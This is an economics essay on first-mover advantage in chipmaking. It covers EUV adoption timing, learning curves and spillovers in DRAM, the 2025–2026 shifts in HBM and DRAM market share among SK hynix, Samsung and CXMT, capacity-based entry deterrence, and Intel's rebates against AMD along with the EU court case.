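In today's money, the early firm gets 22 and the late firm gets 61. Each firm would rather be late, but if one is sure to wait, the other does better to go early, because it would earn nothing if both waited. Neither pays anything extra to be first, so the race uses up none of the profit. In Fudenberg and Tirole's race, by contrast, both firms ended up with the smaller payoff.

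Both firms again want to go first if the late firm gains less from its better product. Suppose early buyers are reluctant to switch, so each firm earns 3 a year once the mature version is on sale. The early firm now gets 34 and the late firm gets 18. In general, waiting is more profitable when buyers differ widely in how much they will pay for quality, because the two versions then appeal to different customers and both can be profitable.

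Dutta and colleagues also considered an incumbent whose existing profits disappear when it adopts. If those profits are large enough, the entrant adopts first and the incumbent follows with the better version. TSMC, which had the larger foundry business to protect, did adopt EUV after Samsung. But it could keep selling its older processes afterward, so it had less to lose than the incumbent in the model.

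Chipmaking meets one condition of the model, since ASML and other suppliers kept improving the equipment, but it violates the assumption that each firm adopts only once. Samsung could buy newer machines and revise its process, so TSMC's adoption of a better version in 2019 does not explain why it was still ahead in 2026.

Firms may also wait to see whether a technology works. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) cites Heidrun Hoppe's 2000 result that firms wait for one another instead of racing when success is doubtful enough. Suppose adoption costs 60. If the technology works, the first mover takes in 100 and a follower 80, and the follower pays only after seeing that it works. With even odds of success, the first mover expects to lose 10 and the follower to gain 10. Going first becomes profitable once the chance of success passes 60%, but following remains more profitable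 until the chance reaches 75%.

This fits EUV in 2018, when WikiChip Fuse reported that engineers at the conference had little optimism about it. It may also help explain which companies went first. Samsung usually tries a new process on its own phone chips, and Intel tried High-NA on its own notebook processors. A failure at TSMC would immediately harm its customers, so TSMC had more reason to let others experiment.

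In *The Role of Environmental Dynamics in Building a First Mover Advantage Theory* (2007), Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla looked at how fast a technology and its market change. When both change slowly, the first mover has time to build a reputation and secure customers before a better product appears. When both change quickly, an early lead is unlikely to last, because rivals can offer something newer to customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

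Advanced chips mostly belong in the fast category. A new process arrives every two or three years, and Counterpoint estimates that foundry revenue grew by 29% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's short lead fits the prediction, but TSMC's position has lasted through several generations of process technology. TSMC was also a first mover in its business model, as the first company to specialise in making other companies' chips. New processes did not make that model or TSMC's customer relationships obsolete.

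How fast the technology changes also depends on which changes one counts. Cutress expects chipmakers to use High-NA machines for several generations of processes, well into the 2030s, which might give an early user longer to benefit. *Disruptive Timing*, a model of when an entrant should adopt a new technology, distinguishes improvements that reach every user from those that a firm gains only through its own use. TSMC can buy ASML's improved High-NA machines, but not what Intel's engineers have learned about combining the machine with hundreds of other production steps. Intel's early purchase will pay off only if that knowledge is enough to raise its yields when TSMC starts using the same machines.

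## Learning from production and the memory-chip industry

Intel's bet on High-NA depends on learning by doing, which lowers chipmaking costs mostly by raising yields. According to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), as many as 90% of the chips from a new memory process can be faulty at first, and experience can bring that share below 10%.

The memory-chip industry is a good test of whether production experience protects the firms that produce first. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer is working on, and chips of the same generation from different makers are close to interchangeable, so a firm with lower costs can take business from the others. Yet leadership passed from American to Japanese to Korean firms, while the number of large producers fell to three.

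### How early production can keep rivals out

Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled firms whose unit cost depends on how much they have already made. Such a firm should produce more than its current costs seem to justify, because each chip it makes now lowers the cost of later ones. 李, in *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, gives Spence's result that a monopolist that knows future demand and values future profit as highly as present profit should always act as if its unit cost had already reached its final level.

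An extra chip made today permanently moves the firm one place further along the learning curve, so each later chip costs what the one after it would have cost. The extra chip therefore raises the firm's total cost by the cost of the last chip the firm will ever make.

Suppose each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20%, and a firm that has made 1 million chips can make the next one for $10. If it expects to make 16 million in all, its output will double four more times and its unit cost will fall to about $4.10. Suppose also that buyers cut their purchases by 1.8% when the price rises by 1%, in which case a monopolist does best by charging 2.25 times its cost. A firm that ignored learning would apply that markup to its current cost and charge $22.50. A firm that allowed for learning would apply it to its final cost and charge about $9.20, which is less than the chip currently costs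 to make. Selling below current cost can therefore be profitable even for a firm that isn't trying to drive out a rival.

A firm that starts later is still at a disadvantage. Once the leader can make a chip for $4.10, it can sell at $8 for a good profit, while a newcomer loses money on each of its first million chips. The newcomer could treat those losses as an investment, as the leader did, but a generation of memory chips sells for only three to five years, and few buyers may be left by the time the newcomer has caught up.

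The advantage of an early start depends on learning staying inside the firm, but knowledge can spread when engineers change jobs or suppliers work with several chipmakers. If a newcomer learns from the leader's output as well as its own, it starts further down the learning curve. In the extreme case, where a firm learns as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, every firm has the same cost and the early start is worth nothing. The leader also has less reason to sell cheaply at first, because the extra production would lower its competitors' costs too.

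Private learning need not produce a monopoly, either. Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1996), in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, model an industry of many small firms, where each extra unit a firm makes at any one time costs more than the last. Several firms survive, but they all enter at the start, and no firm can profitably enter later. The survivors' later profits only make up for their early losses. As in Riordan and Salant's model of repeated adoption, the market closes to newcomers even though no firm makes an excess profit over its lifetime.

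A chipmaker's early losses are partly useful, because selling below cost gives buyers lower prices and reduces the chipmaker's later costs as it learns from production. When a trading firm buys a faster cable, its money goes to the cable's builder instead. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017), in *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition*, compared competition through below-cost pricing with an ideal planner's choices and found that society lost little from it.

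### What memory makers learned, and from whom

For years the usual estimate was that chip costs fell by 28% with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a government study that had compared average prices with total output. Neither source could show whether a firm learned from its own production or from everyone's.

Their own data covered quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, over seven generations of DRAM from 4K to 16M, each with four times the capacity of the last. They had no cost figures, which firms keep secret, so they inferred costs by assuming Cournot competition, in which a firm's margin depends on its market share and on how sensitive buyers are to price. With the sensitivity assumed above, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost 10% below the price, and one with 36% has a cost 20% below it. Cost here has Spence's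 meaning, the cost of making a chip minus the future savings that making it brings.

On average, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. A producer learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. But the rest of the industry had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so a typical producer gained more of its experience from its rivals' production than from its own.

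Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips noticeably helped with the next in only two cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Entry and exit were consistent with this. Seven firms entered and five left as the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, and four entered and three left as it moved from 64K to 256K.

The averages are more trustworthy than the estimates for single generations. Cumulative output grows over time, so it is hard to separate learning from other causes that steadily lower costs. When Irwin and Klenow also allowed costs to fall over time regardless of output, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for 1M chips dropped from 18% to about 1% and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19% to 32%. The method also assumes that factories have spare capacity, which probably wasn't true in 1988 and early 1989.

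### The value of a head start

Suppose a leader has made 8 million chips of a given generation, a follower has made 1 million, and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience. The follower's disadvantage depends heavily on how much the firms learn from others.

| What another firm's chip is worth | Leader's experience (millions) | Follower's experience (millions) | Follower's extra unit cost |
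|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 95% |
| A third of one's own | 8.3 | 3.7 | 30% |
| A third of one's own, and other firms have made 20 million | 15 | 10.3 | 13% |
| As much as one's own | 9 | 9 | None |

With no spillovers, the leader's 8 million chips put it three doublings ahead, so its cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the follower's. If a rival's chip adds a third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, the leader's output adds 2.7 million chips to the follower's experience, while the follower's adds almost nothing to the leader's. The follower's cost is then about 30% above the leader's, which could still ruin it if the leader priced just above its own cost. With several other producers in the market, the gap shrinks enough that a follower might close it with cheaper labour or a newer factory.

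The next generation of chips then removes most of the leader's remaining cost advantage. If no experience carries over, both firms start with the same costs. Irwin and Klenow estimated that, in the move from 256K to 1M chips, making an old chip added about an eighth as much experience as making a new one. Even with that carry-over, the follower's cost would be only about 10% higher once each firm had made a million of the new chips. A leading memory-chip maker therefore has to rebuild its lead with each generation, every few years.

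### Estimates for today's chip factories

Goldberg and colleagues estimated a learning rate of about 22% in foundries from 2004 to 2019, close to the older figure for memory. They also had to use a model to infer costs from prices. In their data, experience with one technology lowered the cost of others made in the same foundry. If that is right, a foundry keeps more of its lead when the technology changes than the early DRAM makers did, which may help explain how TSMC stayed ahead through several generations.

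They also found that a good deal of learning crosses borders. When they left this out of the model, the estimated learning effect was much smaller, presumably because a foundry's own output explains only part of the fall in its costs.

Learning makes a subsidy more powerful. The money lowers a firm's costs directly, the firm then produces more, and the extra output lowers its costs again through learning. Irwin and Klenow were still doubtful about subsidizing memory chips. Foreign rivals would also learn from the extra output, and any advantage would soon disappear because each generation of chips lasts three to five years and little learning carries over to the next.

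Goldberg and colleagues agree that cross-border learning can spread the benefits, but they do not think a country can count on it, because firms can withhold what they know. If a subsidized firm does this, unsubsidized firms abroad lose sales to it and learn little from it. A government may still have a reason to subsidize, since learning tends to leave an industry with fewer suppliers and a subsidy can keep another one in the market.

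### From American to Japanese to Korean leaders

Of the 32 producers in Irwin and Klenow's data, 16 were American, 10 Japanese, 3 Korean and 3 European. Japanese firms overtook the American ones in the 1980s, and Intel, which had begun as a memory company, gave up DRAM in 1985.

Irwin and Klenow's data do not support the popular explanation that Japanese firms learned faster. Japanese firms in their data had the same learning rate as others and did not start with lower costs. Irwin and Klenow do cite an estimate by William Finan and Chris Amundsen that yields on 16K chips were about 2% in both Japan and America in 1978, but had reached 39% in Japan and 26% in America by 1982.

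Access to other people's knowledge is a more likely explanation. Japan's state-owned telephone company, NTT, gave Japanese chipmakers its designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips at little cost. Goldberg and colleagues recount that the Korean firms that followed, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, made 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985 and bought American firms that already had the engineers they needed. Public money paid for most of Korea's semiconductor research through the 1980s. Japanese companies were more reluctant than American ones to share technology with the Korean firms because they expected to compete with them.

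Trade policy also slowed the Japanese leaders. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the effect on 64K and 256K chips was like a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs. Higher prices must have helped Samsung then, although it might have survived without them.

Only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven generations in the data, and none of them makes DRAM today. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to the American firm Micron in 1998. NEC and Hitachi combined theirs to form Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 after prices slumped and was later bought by Micron. Qimonda, formerly Siemens's memory business, had become insolvent in the slump of 2009. Hyundai took over the chip business of Goldstar's successor, LG, and later became SK hynix. That left Samsung, SK hynix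 and Micron as the only large producers.

Learning explains this last stage poorly. If experience is worth so little in the next generation, newcomers should have kept arriving, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s. They stopped partly because factories cost more with each generation and partly because of the slumps. Because the cost of a DRAM factory is sunk, its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers running costs, and low prices can last for years. To survive, a firm needed both low costs and enough money to outlast its rivals. Experience may also have begun to carry over more strongly after 1992, when Irwin and Klenow's data end.

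### SK hynix's lead in high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and connected closely to a processor so that data can move between them quickly. Most advanced AI processors need it. SK hynix announced the first HBM chips in 2013 and was well ahead of its competitors when demand rose sharply. Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that HBM made SK hynix the largest DRAM producer by revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when it overtook Samsung for the first time in 33 years.

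It soon lost that position. The revenue shares in the table come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), except those for the latest quarter, which come from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

| Quarter | SK hynix, all DRAM | Samsung, all DRAM | CXMT, all DRAM | SK hynix, HBM | Samsung, HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 39% | 33% | 4% | 64% | 15% |
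| Q3 2025 | 33% | 33% | 5% | 56% | 23% |
| Q4 2025 | 32% | 36% | 8% | 57% | 22% |
| Q1 2026 | 29% | 38% | 8% | 58% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | 38% | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | 29% | 38% | 9% | – | – |

Counterpoint first put SK hynix's share for the second quarter of 2026 at 26% and later revised it to 25%. By either figure, the company had lost a third of its share in a year. Its revenue had still risen by 214%, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, but its rivals had grown faster.

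The timing suggests that price changes caused much of this. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix's share of HBM rose slightly, but its share of all DRAM fell by four points. Data centres were buying so much ordinary memory that its price rose sharply, while HBM prices fell slightly. The firm that relied most on HBM was therefore bound to lose share of total revenue.

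A rough calculation separates the two effects. By Counterpoint Research's first estimates, SK hynix had 35% of DRAM revenue and 58% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and HBM made up 40% of its DRAM sales. If total DRAM revenue that quarter is set at 100, SK hynix earned 14 from HBM and 21 from ordinary DRAM, in markets worth 24 and 76. Over the following year the total rose to 469 and HBM revenue nearly doubled, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). That puts HBM at about 48 and ordinary DRAM at 421. If SK hynix had kept the same share of each market, it would have earned about 144, or 31% of the total.

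Its actual share was 29%, so about four of the six points it lost came from a change in what buyers were paying for, and two from losing ground to competitors. With Counterpoint's revised starting figures of 33% and 56%, this change accounts for the whole fall.

SK hynix's low point was lower because it had signed long-term contracts earlier than its competitors, at prices that soon looked cheap. Its recovery in the third quarter of 2026 also came largely from price. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that sharp increases for cloud customers gave SK hynix the fastest price growth of the three large producers.

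In HBM, however, SK hynix lost much of its lead. Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, and the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based this on regional export statistics, so the order could be wrong. If the estimate is right, SK hynix gained share of all DRAM in the same quarter that it lost first place in HBM. By then HBM brought in only about a seventh of SK hynix's DRAM revenue.

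Samsung's opening came with a new generation, HBM4. It built the stacks from a newer type of DRAM than its competitors used, and made the chip at the base of each stack on its own 4nm process. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, points out the risk that yields on a new process are harder to stabilize. Samsung improved them in time to begin commercial shipments in February 2026. SK hynix had told investors and customers to expect its lead in the previous generation to extend to HBM4, but it had trouble with the chip's data signals. Its customer approved the chip late, and volume production slipped to the third quarter.

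This is what we would expect if carry-over is weak. Samsung's foundry has not managed to leapfrog in this way, although it also adopted new processes early. The evidence covers only one generation, however, and HBM4 sales are just beginning. Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

### How CXMT entered the market

CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, is the first newcomer in many years to take a substantial share of DRAM sales. Financial News' *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026) puts its share below 1% in 2023. It was about 5% in the third quarter of 2025, reached 10% during the following year, and was 9% in the third quarter of 2026. State support and the memory shortage explain different parts of this growth.

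Public support mattered most in the years before the shortage. The city of Hefei helped to found CXMT and pay for its first factory. CXMT has said that its early work drew on technical documents from Qimonda, the German company that failed in 2009. This fits Goldberg and colleagues' view that newcomers need foreign technology. CXMT then had to get through the costly early part of the learning curve, and it was still small during the 2023 slump. More experienced firms had failed in earlier slumps, and a company that depended on ordinary lenders would have struggled to keep expanding.

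It is harder to say how much public money this took. Local governments provide much of China's support, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate subsidies for the industry as a whole, so their figures do not show whether CXMT received an unusual amount.

The shortage explains more of CXMT's later profits. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reports that CXMT went from a loss to a profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 89.5%. The company credited the shortage, higher prices, larger sales and lower production costs.

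At such prices, being behind on cost hardly matters. CXMT spends about 10.5 yuan to make what it sells for 100, a margin of about 90%. A competitor that could make the same chips for half as much would have a margin of about 95%. If prices fell by four-fifths and costs stayed the same, CXMT's margin would be 48% and the competitor's 74%. CXMT would still cover its production costs, but it would have much less left over for research and new factories.

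The shortage also prevented the three large established producers from keeping others out as experienced producers do in Spence's argument, by selling more at a lower price. They had little spare output, and most of their new factories will not open until 2028. They were also moving capacity to servers and newer products, which left buyers of ordinary memory looking for any available supplier.

Counterpoint first estimated that CXMT's revenue rose 716% on the year in the second quarter of 2026, and that revenue at Nanya, a small Taiwanese producer outside China's subsidy programme, rose 690%. The shortage alone was evidently enough for a small firm selling ordinary DRAM to grow that fast. Counterpoint has since raised its estimate of CXMT's share for that quarter from 7% to 10%, so CXMT probably outgrew Nanya by a fair margin. CXMT was adding capacity and had strong demand at home.

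Part of CXMT's gain came from the boom in ordinary DRAM prices, which raised its share of the total because it had no measurable HBM sales. By the same arithmetic as for SK hynix, if CXMT's share of ordinary DRAM had stayed constant from the third quarter of 2025, its share of all DRAM would have risen from 5% to about 6%. The other three percentage points came from producing more or from its prices rising faster than other firms' prices, and revenue figures cannot separate the two.

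So public backing probably allowed CXMT to have working factories when the shortage came, and the shortage then made them profitable much sooner than learning alone would have. CXMT's stock-market listing in July 2026 gives it another source of money. Chen (2026), in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*, reports that investors valued the company at $545 billion two weeks later.

CXMT has yet to show that it can compete when memory is plentiful. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) note in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it still trails the leaders in process technology. Like SMIC, it cannot buy EUV machines. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share may slip further as the leaders sell more HBM4, but such a fall would again be weak evidence that it was losing customers. The better test will come after 2028, when the new factories open and the established producers can afford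 to cut prices.

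## How a leader keeps rivals out: Intel's contracts and Nvidia's software

Most of CXMT's difficulties came from the technology itself or from export controls, but a leading firm can also create obstacles. It can build extra capacity to discourage entrants, pay customers to buy little from a rival, or supply software that works only with its own products. The kind of barrier protecting the leader matters because a competition authority can ban a contract but can't make a chip factory cheap.

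### When extra capacity deters an entrant

An incumbent can threaten a price war against any entrant without committing to one. An entrant should ignore the threat if the incumbent would earn more by sharing the market after entry. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent could deter entry by building capacity in advance. In 1980 Avinash Dixit asked whether the incumbent would want to use that capacity against an entrant. It often would, because it has already paid for the capacity and saves little by leaving it idle.

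Suppose an incumbent earns 100 if it has the market to itself and 40 if it shares the market. To fight a price war, it needs extra capacity that costs 35, and it would earn 10 from the war after paying for that capacity.

| What happens | Incumbent's payoff if it buys capacity only to fight | Incumbent's payoff if it has bought capacity in advance | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 100 | 65 | 0 |
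| The entrant comes in and the incumbent shares the market | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Without the capacity, the incumbent would get 40 by sharing the market and 10 by fighting, so it would share. The entrant knows this and comes in. If the incumbent has already spent 35 on the capacity, it gets 10 by fighting and only 5 by sharing, so it would fight. The entrant stays out and the incumbent keeps 65, which is 25 more than it would have had by sharing without the capacity.

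The threat is empty whenever the incumbent would earn more by sharing than by fighting after entry. In this example, once the incumbent has paid for the capacity, fighting brings it 5 more than sharing, whatever the capacity cost. But if the capacity cost more than 60, the incumbent would do better to share the market than to buy it. The cost also has to be sunk. If the incumbent could resell the capacity for 20, sharing would bring it 25 and the entrant could again ignore the threat.

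Deterrence is often cheaper than this, because the incumbent can use the capacity even if nobody enters. Suppose that in the earlier market, where buyers want 120 − *P* units a year, a unit of capacity costs 30 a year and production costs nothing more. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would build 45 units and earn 2,025. If it built 50, it would sell them at 70 each and earn 2,000. An entrant facing those 50 units would do best to add 20, which would lower the price to 50 and leave the entrant with 400 before its fixed costs. If its fixed costs were 450, it would stay out. Against 45 units, it would have earned 506 before fixed costs and entered. The five extra units therefore keep the entrant out and reduce the incumbent's profit by 25 a year.

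This strategy has a limit. After entry, each unit up to the fiftieth adds to the incumbent's revenue, but a fifty-first would lower the price enough to reduce that revenue. The incumbent would leave any capacity beyond fifty units idle, and an entrant could predict this. So if the entrant's fixed costs were only 300, no amount of capacity would keep it out.

Chip factories suit this theory because most of their cost is sunk. But a threat to flood the market works only if the incumbent has spare output, and the large memory makers had none when CXMT expanded.

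### How Intel's rebates worked

Intel and AMD make x86 processors, the kind most PC software runs on. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) puts their combined share of PC processors at 95%. Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA tried and failed to break into the market in the 1990s and early 2000s.

Intel was much larger than AMD, and in the early 2000s it paid PC makers through a programme called "Intel Inside". *The Dynamics of Technology Adoption and Vertical Restraints* (Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky, 2017) describes a mixture of rebates and advertising subsidies, some of which depended on how little the PC maker bought from AMD. Intel's arrangement with HP limited AMD processors to 5% of HP's business PCs, and Dell used no AMD processors. Intel's payments to Dell reached $603 million in one quarter, in 2000 dollars.

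A conditional rebate can be much harder to match than an ordinary discount. Suppose a PC maker needs 100 processors. Intel charges $100 each, but refunds $10 on each one if the PC maker buys at least 95 from it. Buying all 100 from Intel then costs $9,000. If the PC maker buys 20 from AMD instead, it loses the whole refund and pays Intel $8,000 for the other 80. AMD has to sell its 20 for $1,000, or $50 each, to match Intel's offer. If the PC maker can switch only 10 processors, the other 90 already cost $9,000, so AMD has to give its 10 away to match.

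A rival that could supply all 100 would have to go no lower than $90. The rebate therefore does the most harm to a rival too small to replace Intel completely, as AMD was. Intel's average on Eizenberg and colleagues' index of production capacity was about four times AMD's.

### What the rebates did to AMD's sales

Eizenberg and colleagues tracked American sales of individual PC product lines from 2002 to 2009 and measured the share of each line that contained an AMD processor. When Intel paid a PC maker more or restricted it more tightly, the PC maker used fewer AMD processors, as one would expect if the restrictions were binding.

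A PC maker also used fewer AMD processors when Intel restricted *other* PC makers. Eizenberg and colleagues attribute this to expectations about AMD's future supply. A PC maker redesigning its products around AMD's processors needs to know that AMD will be able to deliver them in a few years. If AMD can't sell to the largest PC makers, it will have less money for new factories, which gives the remaining PC makers more reason to stay with Intel. Consistent with this, PC makers bought more from AMD when its capacity was larger and when lawsuits made it more likely that Intel would have to lift the restrictions.

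The contracts could therefore turn AMD's small size into a lasting disadvantage. They were a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition, because Intel did not have to compensate customers for losing an AMD rebate.

AMD's share of PC sales rose from about 10% to 20% during 2006, as Intel loosened the restrictions in its contracts, but fell back to 12.5% by 2009. The contracts cannot have been AMD's only problem. Intel launched its much-improved Core processors in 2006, which may explain why AMD could not keep its gains.

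Eizenberg and colleagues did not calculate whether the programme harmed buyers. PC makers competed fiercely and may have passed much of the money on as lower prices, and building every product around one supplier's processors may have saved them money. The study cites earlier work by Lee, Pechy and Sovinsky, who found that Intel's advertising subsidies cost it more than they brought in. This suggests that Intel was paying to weaken AMD as well as to sell processors.

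### How the European case ended

AMD complained to competition authorities around the world, which led to a European Commission investigation and then to 16 years of decisions and appeals. *Microprocessors market* (2025), by the General Court of the European Union, summarizes them.

| Date | Decision | Intel's fine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | The Commission finds that Intel abused its dominant position | €1.06 billion |
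| June 2014 | The General Court dismisses Intel's appeal | €1.06 billion |
| September 2017 | The Court of Justice sends the case back to the General Court | Under review |
| January 2022 | The General Court annuls much of the 2009 decision | None |
| September 2023 | The Commission imposes a new fine for the conduct still at issue | €376 million |
| October 2024 | The Court of Justice upholds the 2022 annulment | €376 million |
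| December 2025 | The General Court reduces the new fine | €237 million |

The 2009 decision covered the conditional rebates and what competition lawyers call "naked restrictions", which were payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo for delaying or limiting particular products with AMD processors. The courts upheld the findings on naked restrictions and rejected those on rebates.

The rebate findings depended on whether a competitor as efficient as Intel could have matched Intel's offer. In the example above, a rival whose processors cost $45 to make could match the rebate if the PC maker could switch 20 processors to it, but not if the PC maker could switch only 10. Outsiders find it hard to check how many processors a customer could switch. LexBlog reports that the General Court found the Commission's tests flawed and faulted the Commission for not properly assessing how much of the market the rebates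 covered or how long they lasted. The court found only that the Commission had failed to prove harm, not that the rebates were harmless.

In 2025 the General Court reduced the fine because the naked restrictions had affected relatively few computers, 8.2% of the units concerned, and because a year had passed between some of the restrictions. Intel appealed again, according to MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026), so the reduced fine may not be final.

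Intel paid AMD much sooner, settling AMD's claims for $1.25 billion in 2009. The European fine looks like a weak deterrent, because it is less than half of what Intel paid Dell in the quarter when it paid the most, and it came 18 years after the conduct ended.

### Whether Intel would have innovated faster without AMD

Shutting out a rival might harm buyers by raising prices or slowing progress. Goettler and Gordon estimated both effects for PC processors and found that, without AMD, prices would have been much higher but progress slightly faster.

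In the model, Intel and AMD each sell one processor, and every quarter they choose its price and how much to spend on research. Research either makes the firm's processor 20% better or leaves it unchanged. Spending more makes an improvement more likely. A firm that is behind gets more from each dollar, because it can learn from what the leader has already done. Buyers decide each quarter whether to replace the processor they own, and they take into account that a better or cheaper one will probably come along soon.

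Goettler and Gordon fitted this model to data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, production costs, sales, research spending and processor speeds. AMD spent about a quarter as much on research as Intel but offered similar processors from 1999, so the model has to include a large advantage for the firm that is catching up. AMD's market share never exceeded 22% while its processors were faster, which the model explains by a strong buyer preference for Intel, worth $194 per processor.

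Intel had a competitor throughout the period, so the data contain no direct evidence of what it would have done alone. Goettler and Gordon used the estimated model to simulate the industry 10,000 times under different conditions. In the last column of the table, a second firm as strong as Intel replaces AMD.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two firms like Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
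| Chance that the best processor improves in a given quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
| Buyers' gain, present value | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion |
| Firms' profit, present value | $408 billion | $567 billion | $400 billion |

The best processor improves 4.2% faster when Intel is alone, but Intel spends twice as much on research as the two firms did together. Prices are about 50% higher, and buyers lose $121 billion in present value, or about $12 billion a year. Intel's extra profit is larger than the buyers' loss, so profits and buyers' benefits together are about 1% higher under monopoly. The last column shows a similar pattern for two equally strong firms. They compete so hard on price that they have less reason to pay for research, yet buyers do best with them because processors are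 cheap.

### Why a monopolist has to keep improving a durable product

Processors do not wear out in normal use, so once everybody owns one, a company can sell more only by persuading owners to replace theirs. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had already sold.

According to the estimates, a buyer would pay about $51 for a 20% improvement in a processor that will last four years, but would pay $48 to avoid the trouble of replacing the old one. Someone who bought a computer last quarter therefore has almost no reason to pay for one 20% improvement, and Intel has to get several such steps ahead of its old products before their owners will buy again. In the simulations, the average upgrade improved quality by 261% when AMD was present and 410% when Intel was alone, because higher prices led people to wait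 longer.

That explains why a monopolist innovates at all. It innovates slightly faster than the two rivals because it can charge more for each improvement. The replacement effect is weaker here than in Arrow's example because Intel earns nothing more from a processor it has already sold, so selling a new one doesn't displace income from the old one.

The result depends on the industry. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel as a monopolist could have relied on sales to them and would have innovated less than it did with AMD in the market. In the model, competition also speeds up innovation when buyers care more about quality and less about price. When firms learn from each other at 30% to 40% of the estimated level, two equal firms innovate faster than a monopolist. When they learn nothing from each other, the follower eventually gives up and the leader slows down, much as in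 the patent races where a head start is decisive.

The finding also reverses if firms ignore the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand. Prices are then lower, and the two rivals innovate slightly faster than a monopolist. An economist who did not account for processors being durable could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same data.

### Why shutting AMD out of part of the market helped buyers in the model

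Goettler and Gordon also simulated a restriction closer to Intel's contracts, in which AMD can't sell to a fixed share of buyers. Intel's profit margins keep rising as that share grows. Innovation is fastest when AMD is shut out of half the market, at 4.8% above its rate with no exclusion. Buyers are best off when the share is 40%, although they gain only a little. When AMD is shut out of the whole market, buyers are worse off than with no exclusion.

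Partial exclusion can help buyers because its harms and benefits grow at different rates as more of the market is closed to AMD. Intel charges one price everywhere in the model, so competition from AMD in the open part of the market also holds down the price in the closed part. Exclusion also raises Intel's margins, which makes research more rewarding, and buyers benefit from each improvement for as long as later processors build on it. Once more than 40% of the market is closed, the rise in prices outweighs the gain from better processors.

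The model's result is weak support for Intel's actual contracts. The model has no entry or exit, so AMD stays in business however many customers it loses. It also has no limits on production capacity. Eizenberg and colleagues found that PC makers avoided AMD partly because they doubted its capacity, and that restrictions on some customers discouraged others. If exclusion also reduces what AMD can invest in factories, an exclusion that starts at 40% may grow.

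Goettler and Gordon leave PC makers out of their model and treat buyers as free to choose either processor. But some of their data come from years when Intel was paying PC makers to avoid AMD, so part of the $194 preference for Intel they estimate may be the effect of those contracts. If so, their comparison of Intel with and without AMD starts from a market that Intel had already partly closed to AMD.

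### What Intel's later losses add

Intel's market share has fallen a long way since then. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel sold 69.3% of x86 processors for PCs and servers in the second quarter of 2026, the first time its quarterly share had been below 70% since 1995. AMD had 30.7% overall and 34.5% in servers.

Intel's share rose slightly in the third quarter, from 65.9% to 66.1%, on a broader count that includes processors for games consoles and other devices, though it had been 69.1% a year earlier (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). The gain came from desktop PCs, where Intel took about five percentage points from AMD (Amir, 2026, *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*). AMD's share of servers kept growing, to 35.5%.

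Unit shares may understate AMD's position in servers. AMD took 46.2% of x86 server revenue in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*. Intel counts processors for networking and storage equipment as server products, but AMD does not. Martin reports that if both companies counted the same way, AMD would have had 46.4% of server units in the second quarter.

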